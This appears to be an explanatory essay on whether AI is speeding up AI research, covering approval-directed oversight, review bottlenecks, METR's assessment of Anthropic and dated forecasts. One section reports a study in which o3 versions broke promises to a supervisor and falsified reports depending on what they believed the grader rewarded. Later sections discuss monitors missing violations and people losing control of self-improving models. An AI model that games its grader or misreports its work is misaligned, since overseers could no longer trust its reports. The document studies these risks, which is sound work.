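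This design needs more than a yes or no from the overseer. Christiano describes an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will hold. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. On a graded scale, a safe crossing might get 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's is now higher, so the agent takes the detour. Yes-or-no approval causes the same problem in a research loop when a change will probably help a little but could do serious harm.

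The agent acts only when an action looks good to both it and its overseer, so the less capable of the two limits what the agent can do. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse such proposals and give up a large range of things the system could do for them. He proposes making the overseer more capable along with the agent, in small steps, with AI assistants helping at each one. In the forecast, however, only the system is sure to improve. A person who can judge the first generation may be unable to judge the fiftieth, so Christiano's theory supports the forecast only if the approver gets a lot of reliable help.

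Yudkowsky thinks Christiano is too optimistic about how robust the design is, because of the generalisations a system would form when it learns to predict a person. Christiano recognises the related problem that an agent looking for the highest rating might find actions the overseer rates highly only because they are hard to understand. He suggests using approval to guide the agent's internal steps too. The agent would then avoid searching for such actions, because the overseer wouldn't approve of the search. Approval can't guide every step, since predicting it takes computing steps of its own, and at some level the agent has to follow simple rules. Christiano replies that a goal-directed agent has the same limitation.

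One defender of the idea considers it critical that developers don't train the agent to maximise the ratings it receives, and instead have it act on a separate prediction of approval. But developers of today's reasoning models do train them to maximise a score.

### Training that teaches models to please their grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act alike, so people who only approve the results can't tell them apart.

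In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users or company leaders who preferred another. A second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often, but their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

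The researchers then applied the method to honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep its promise or break it to complete a coding task. The documents presented OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
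|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late version did what it had promised depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

The grader was automated, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat a human approver. The models also lacked the safety training of released models, and the trend was weaker on some coding tests. But a self-improvement loop has a similar structure if approvals feed into training or decide which version is kept. The loop then reinforces whatever wins approval, which may include skill at looking good to the approver. Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They also doubt that more varied training tasks alone would remove it, because a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences scores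 well on those too.

### How missed flaws add up

Even an honest system makes mistakes, and an approver will miss some of them. Suppose 5 percent of generations introduce a flaw and the approver catches four in five. One percent of generations then contain a flaw that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such flaw in 50 generations is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

This assumes independence, which means that the chance of introducing a flaw and missing it is the same in every generation, whatever happened before. The value of a second approver also depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things:

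| Who checks each generation | Chance of a missed flaw in 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 92% |
| One approver who catches four in five | 40% |
| Two such approvers with independent misses | 10% |
| Two such approvers who miss the same flaws | 40% |

To bring the risk down to 5 percent, a single approver would have to catch about 49 flaws in 50.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for a system that builds its own successor. A flaw in the verifier could let through more flaws later, and the results may get harder to judge as the system improves. If the approver's catch rate fell steadily from four in five to one in two over the 50 generations, the risk would rise from 40 to about 59 percent. However, someone may find and repair an old flaw several generations later, so the formula overstates how many flaws remain at the end. Flaws may also cluster in a few risky generations, which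 lowers the chance of having any but raises the chance of getting several together.

Anthropic raises a similar possibility in *When AI builds itself*. Misaligned behaviour is rare in today's models, but it could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

### What people still add

The same essay describes a study of how well Claude chooses the next step in research. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.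 Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

As a check, Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. In this set, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people went wrong, so the 64 percent figure doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than people. If all research consisted of these two kinds of moment, researchers would have to go wrong at about 68 percent of them for Claude to have the better idea half the time. The judge was also a Claude model, but the second result makes it unlikely that it simply favoured Claude's ideas. The comparison suggests that people and models go wrong at different moments, which is a good reason to combine their judgement.

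However, an approver who rejects a weak suggestion from Claude can't contribute a better one unless they can also explain it. Even a few words can help, as the vague starting directions did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study.

Anthropic also measures how often Claude needs more than approval. A coding session counts as successful if a Claude judge finds that Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. At that rate, if a generation took ten such tasks and their outcomes were independent, only about 6 percent of generations would get through without a correction or a failure. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, and also at deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach is a dead end, both of which an approver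 has to do.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, with Claude writing most of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the code. An engineer who used to spend one hour a day reading colleagues' changes would now need eight hours to read them as carefully. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Its staff also have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

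In response, Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some that people don't, but about two thirds would still have passed both checks.

It is hard to measure how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them, because the click looks the same whether or not they read them. The closest data show how much of the work a person sees at all. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee agents, and how compute is allocated. 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*,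 reports the company's own figures for August. About 30,000 agents were working at the same time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. This figure counts only what the monitor stopped, so it is not an error rate.

People look at very little of this themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the problem on 29 November. According to a German summary of the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people examined about 50 of them. If one in a thousand of the flagged transcripts contained a serious problem, a random sample of 50 would have only a 5 percent chance of including any of those hundred.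 Reviewers can do better by starting with the most suspicious cases, but they then depend on the monitor to rank the cases correctly.

Each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help, so people still do more than approve on most of these tasks. But the work they would have to check is growing much faster than the time they have.

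### Approvers, partners or decision-makers

One response is that occasional approval will be enough because AI systems will do the detailed checking. Chief executives already rely on auditors in this way when they sign accounts without adding up the figures again. Automated checks can also grow with the amount of work, while human review can't. A person has little to add where a proof checker or a good test suite can settle a question. Anthropic considers it possible that future models will be well enough aligned to find new solutions to the safety problem, or wise enough to stop development if they can't find any.

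Current systems are not reliable enough for this when they have to judge another model's conduct. ai-monitor reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of known violations by another model, so it caught about four in five, like the approver in the example. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51 percent. With that miss rate, the chance of an unnoticed flaw in 50 generations would be about 73 percent. Adding a human approver would help a great deal if the person noticed different things from the checker, but less if the person mainly read the checker's report.

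In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute's leaders, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warn that AI development could speed up while "the ability to monitor those systems weakens", though they call this forecast highly uncertain. They say more firmly that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

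In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue that people should remain research partners and that developers should build AI specifically to work with them, an approach they call "co-improvement". People and AI would jointly choose problems, create benchmarks, design experiments and analyse errors, and both would get better at research in the process. Developers would build tests of how well a model collaborates and train it to score better, as they did for coding.

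Weston and Foerster argue that having people and AI do research together would be both faster and safer than removing people from the loop. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and because a capable partner could shorten the long effort, including many dead ends, that past breakthroughs took. It would be safer because people could steer at every step, whereas an autonomous system told to "solve AI" might leave human needs out of its idea of a solution. Weston and Foerster contrast their view with that of researchers who want AI to learn mainly from its own experience. Those researchers acknowledge that such learning gives people fewer chances to intervene and therefore requires "a high bar of trust and responsibility".

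The claim about safety is stronger. A person who helped design an experiment knows what a suspicious result would look like and can explain a better idea instead of just rejecting a bad one. The claim about speed holds only while people contribute something that AI can't do as well. Anthropic's study of next steps suggests that they still did in early 2026, but the review bottleneck shows how quickly human involvement can become the slowest part of the work. Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares the two approaches. Practice has also moved away from their proposal. According to 杨, AI led under 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development in February and 26 percent in August, with people giving high-level instructions and supervising, though none of the work was fully autonomous.

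Others want people to keep the power to decide, however much of the research AI does. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a white paper on the risk of an intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they call for independent evaluators, mandatory incident reporting, greater government insight into automated AI research, and ways to slow or pause it. These proposals would let governments see what is happening and stop it, without requiring people to make any particular research decision. Hinton and his co-authors consider an explosion far from certain, but warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close".

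The British government went further on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham calls on all countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would rest on four safeguards:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
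- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

The first safeguard would allow a loop in which people only approve, provided they understand enough to notice when something is going wrong. Without that understanding, their power to withhold approval is of little use. The call doesn't specify how much people must understand, or which decisions they may leave to AI.

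Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement so that people stay in the loop. White (2026) describes the proposal in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December. The limit would slow the research enough for people to judge it. If a proper review of a new version took a month, for example, no generation could be shorter than a month, however quickly the system could build its successor.

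## How much AI already speeds up AI research, and how near forecasters think the scenario is

Whether AI research needs a speed limit depends partly on how much AI is already speeding it up, and the best evidence comes from Amodei's company, Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on staff numbers, training compute, AI use, and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

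### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or because other companies may tune their models more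 closely to benchmarks.

The result is a ratio, so it also depends on the earlier period. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in 2024 and 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration, and METR lists this among the ways it could be wrong. The choice of tasks matters too. Benjamin Todd wrote in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had started. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, whose upper end depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop.

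Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models' scores rule out that explanation, but outsiders can't test those models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which began in late 2025. It guesses that AI now causes about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more at the start.

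Readers cannot check how METR arrived at that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic argued that the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

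Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

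### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. A day after the assessment appeared, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold.

Cotra starts from the two sources of effective compute, more training compute and better algorithms. If both normally contribute equally, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, as in the example from Anthropic's policy. If algorithms provide two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

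Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so output rises with the square root of labour when compute follows its previous trend. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would then have to do four to nine times as much work.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips grew quickly enough to make up for the rising difficulty. The number of human researchers still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the speed-up from AI would have to be about tenfold, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes. That would help far more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher, because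 a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

The second step is very sensitive to how much labour matters:

| Weight of labour in research | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One third | 8 times | 27 times |

The last row uses the weight derived earlier from companies' spending on compute. METR's lower estimate matters just as much. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the first two steps give a speed-up of about 2.6 to 3.2 instead of 4 to 9.

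Cotra notes that her tenfold figure fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say internal models speed them up about 12 times. But the possible range is so wide that many other self-reports would also have fit, and such self-reports have been badly wrong before.

### How much of the acceleration came from research compute

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it almost certainly did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but he points out that it did not rule out faster growth in research compute.

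He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. A company that wants the most progress for its money would keep adding chips until the value of another chip fell back to its original level. In this formula, that happens when research compute has grown by the same factor as labour.

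Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and the company responds by using four times as much research compute. Progress is then four times as fast. Labour contributes a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and compute a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that 80 percent is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and research compute for 36 percent. The remaining 20 percent has other causes.

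The interviews fit this account. One researcher told METR that people could "spam 10 ideas" to see what worked. Another said that ideas and compute, not code, were now the only bottlenecks.

The weakest assumption, as Tadepalli acknowledges, is that additional compute always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and from paying customers, and both may get more expensive as it needs more. But for AI's share to return to 80 percent, the cost of further compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but that would bring the share back to 80 percent only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a laboratory that constantly reconsiders how it uses compute.

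He suspects that METR counted the additional research compute as part of AI's effect, because the chips only became so useful once AI could keep them in use. That is a reasonable way to estimate what would have happened without AI, but the question for the forecast is what would have happened with AI and without the additional chips. In the example, progress would then have been 2.1 times as fast instead of four times.

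The difference also matters for regulation. If research compute drives much of the acceleration, a legal cap on that compute would slow progress more than METR's 80 percent figure implies. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has proposed such a cap.

### Why neither result shows a loop on fixed compute

Anthropic's compute grew greatly during the period METR studied. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so we can't tell from it how much went to research.

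METR excluded only *faster* growth in training compute, so the doubled pace still includes the effect of growth at the old rate. Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to add one unit of progress a year. At the doubled pace, training compute still adds one unit and algorithms add three. If all compute had stopped growing in October 2025, the unit from training compute would have been lost, leaving at most three, or one and a half times the old pace. The total would have been lower still, because a growing number of experiments helped produce the algorithmic progress.

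The rest would then shrink as ideas got harder to find, unless AI's contribution to research grew fast enough to compensate. The central question about a loop on fixed compute is whether it would. METR's result shows that AI already has a large effect on research, but not whether that effect will grow fast enough. If Tadepalli is right, more of the acceleration came from chips, and the loop is weaker than it looks. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted would probably be the most useful evidence on this point.

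### Code counts and self-reports

Anthropic's internal figures sound more dramatic. Claude writes over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges, and the typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey, the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI as without it.

None of these figures converts directly into research progress. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code implies if nothing but coding got faster. With half of all working time spent on coding, his simplest model gives a gain in research output of:

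8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The gain is between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so they must be writing code about 23 times as fast per hour to produce eight times as much, which frees a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they would have moved most of their time into coding, and writing it about five times as fast would be enough. Kwa gets a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

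These estimates assume that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone and says others at METR disagree.

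The self-reports are even less reliable. In that early trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) cites this 40-point error as a reason to distrust surveys on productivity, including its own. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR 2026). Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial probably underestimates the gain.

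Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, explains what a fourfold productivity gain would mean. Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In the spring, Greenblatt considered a gain that large very unlikely and guessed that the real speed-up was about 1.55 times.

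These estimates differ greatly from Cotra's tenfold speed-up. Some of the difference may arise because Kwa used data from the spring and ignored any help with work other than coding. Tadepalli's argument could explain much of the rest. If labour became 2.5 times as productive and research compute also rose to 2.5 times its old trend, research would progress 2.5 times as fast. That is about what Cotra's first step requires, and nobody would need to be ten times as productive. Kwa's estimate and METR's would then both be right, but outsiders would need Anthropic's figures for research compute to confirm this.

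### Time horizons

Public models have also improved faster. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's time horizons for OpenAI's models, which rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every five months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours. That figure comes from new, harder tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the twelve hours Anthropic cites for Claude Opus 4.6.

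If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month of about 167 hours in the late summer of 2027 and a working year about thirteen months later. By comparison, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) said AI might match human researchers on challenging projects of several months "in under a decade". But research projects are much harder to score than the tasks behind the 27-hour figure, which all have answers that a program or person can check. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

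### How Anthropic came to meet its own threshold

Under Anthropic's policy, an observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress is a reason for stronger precautions if it is plausibly due in large part to AI. The company's account of how close it was to such a doubling changed a great deal between April and November.

In April, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling and mostly helped with engineering rather than research judgement. Its February risk report had relied on a survey of staff about what Claude could do. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and wording. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because other evidence supported this.

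In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

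METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The numerical difference in dispute is small, but it has large consequences because the policy depends on whether the number is above or below two.

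In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment, published the same week, as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company amended the filing and declared that the threshold had been met, relying on its forecast for future models.

Anthropic and Cotra therefore agree on whether the threshold has been met, but for different reasons. If, as Tadepalli argues, AI directly caused only 44 percent of the acceleration, it is debatable whether AI was responsible "in large part", and the observed doubling might not meet the threshold on its own. Anthropic's forecast does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

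### Dates and the reasons behind them

The best-known forecast from before METR's assessment is by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who used only public information. In *Import AI 455*, published in May, Clark (2026) "reluctantly" estimated at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a slightly under 30 percent chance of full automation of AI research by the same date, up from about 15 percent, and calls these guesses unstable. The post also predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas, and would take a person years or even decades. It is therefore consistent to expect dramatic progress in software and still think it more likely than not that people will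 be doing part of the research in 2029.

Several people moved towards earlier dates because of METR's assessment. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her calculation holds only if each improvement in AI speeds up researchers enough to more than offset ideas getting harder to find. One year of data from a company with rapidly growing compute can't establish that.

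Todd reached a similar date by extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI leads. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting Claude to lead most of it by mid-2027 and, plausibly, to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Growth doesn't have to accelerate for this to happen at around those dates. AI's share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and a straight line through those two points passes 50 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent a year later. But that projection holds only if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, which few people on either side of the debate believe.

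The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reported that events had progressed about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. A post on the blog Second Thoughts cites this figure and argues that the most important part of the forecast is how much AI speeds up AI research. But in spring 2026, the project shortened its timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI system that can do all of a laboratory's coding, earlier than his previous estimate of late 2029. Mowshowitz reads the twofold speed-up that METR found as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

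| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI can build its successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Spring 2026 | AI can do all the coding | Median earlier than late 2029 |
| Todd | November 2026 | Nearly full automation of research at Anthropic | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
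| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because they predict different events. An automated coder could arrive years before an automated researcher, and superintelligence might take longer still. None of the forecasts specifies that compute stays fixed, so all of them could come true while companies keep buying chips.

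People who expect a much longer wait tend to explain why without estimating a date. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes its timelines as "substantially longer" than the scenario's and mentions credible researchers whose timelines are longer still. Its title refers to the limit that Lambert also invokes, set by the parts of research that AI can't speed up. Anyone who expects the scenario to be decades away now has to explain why those parts didn't prevent the pace at Anthropic from roughly doubling, or why they will soon prevent it from rising further.

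### Which doubts survive

The measurements count most against the claim that AI's help has no visible effect on the pace of progress. Naam could reasonably make that claim in September, but METR has since found acceleration at Anthropic. Lambert's prediction that the trend will look close to linear in hindsight is also harder to defend now, though a single year is too short to refute it.

Doubts about reliability are also weaker. Models that complete half of all 27-hour tasks can still contribute to research if their failures are easy to detect. Failures are easy to detect much more often in code than in research plans, and METR's interviews suggest that people still make the most important contributions.

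The sceptics' argument about compute is as strong as it was. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next year, but Anthropic can keep adding chips, whereas a self-improvement loop on fixed compute cannot. If Tadepalli is right, the past year even supports the argument, because a laboratory with excellent AI researchers still needed far more experiments to benefit from those researchers.

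The new data barely test Reed's objection about feedback from the world. He expected AI to improve quickly on tasks where it could practise and check its answers, and more slowly on others. AECI and the headline time horizons mostly cover tasks of the first kind, so they would look much the same whether he was right or wrong.
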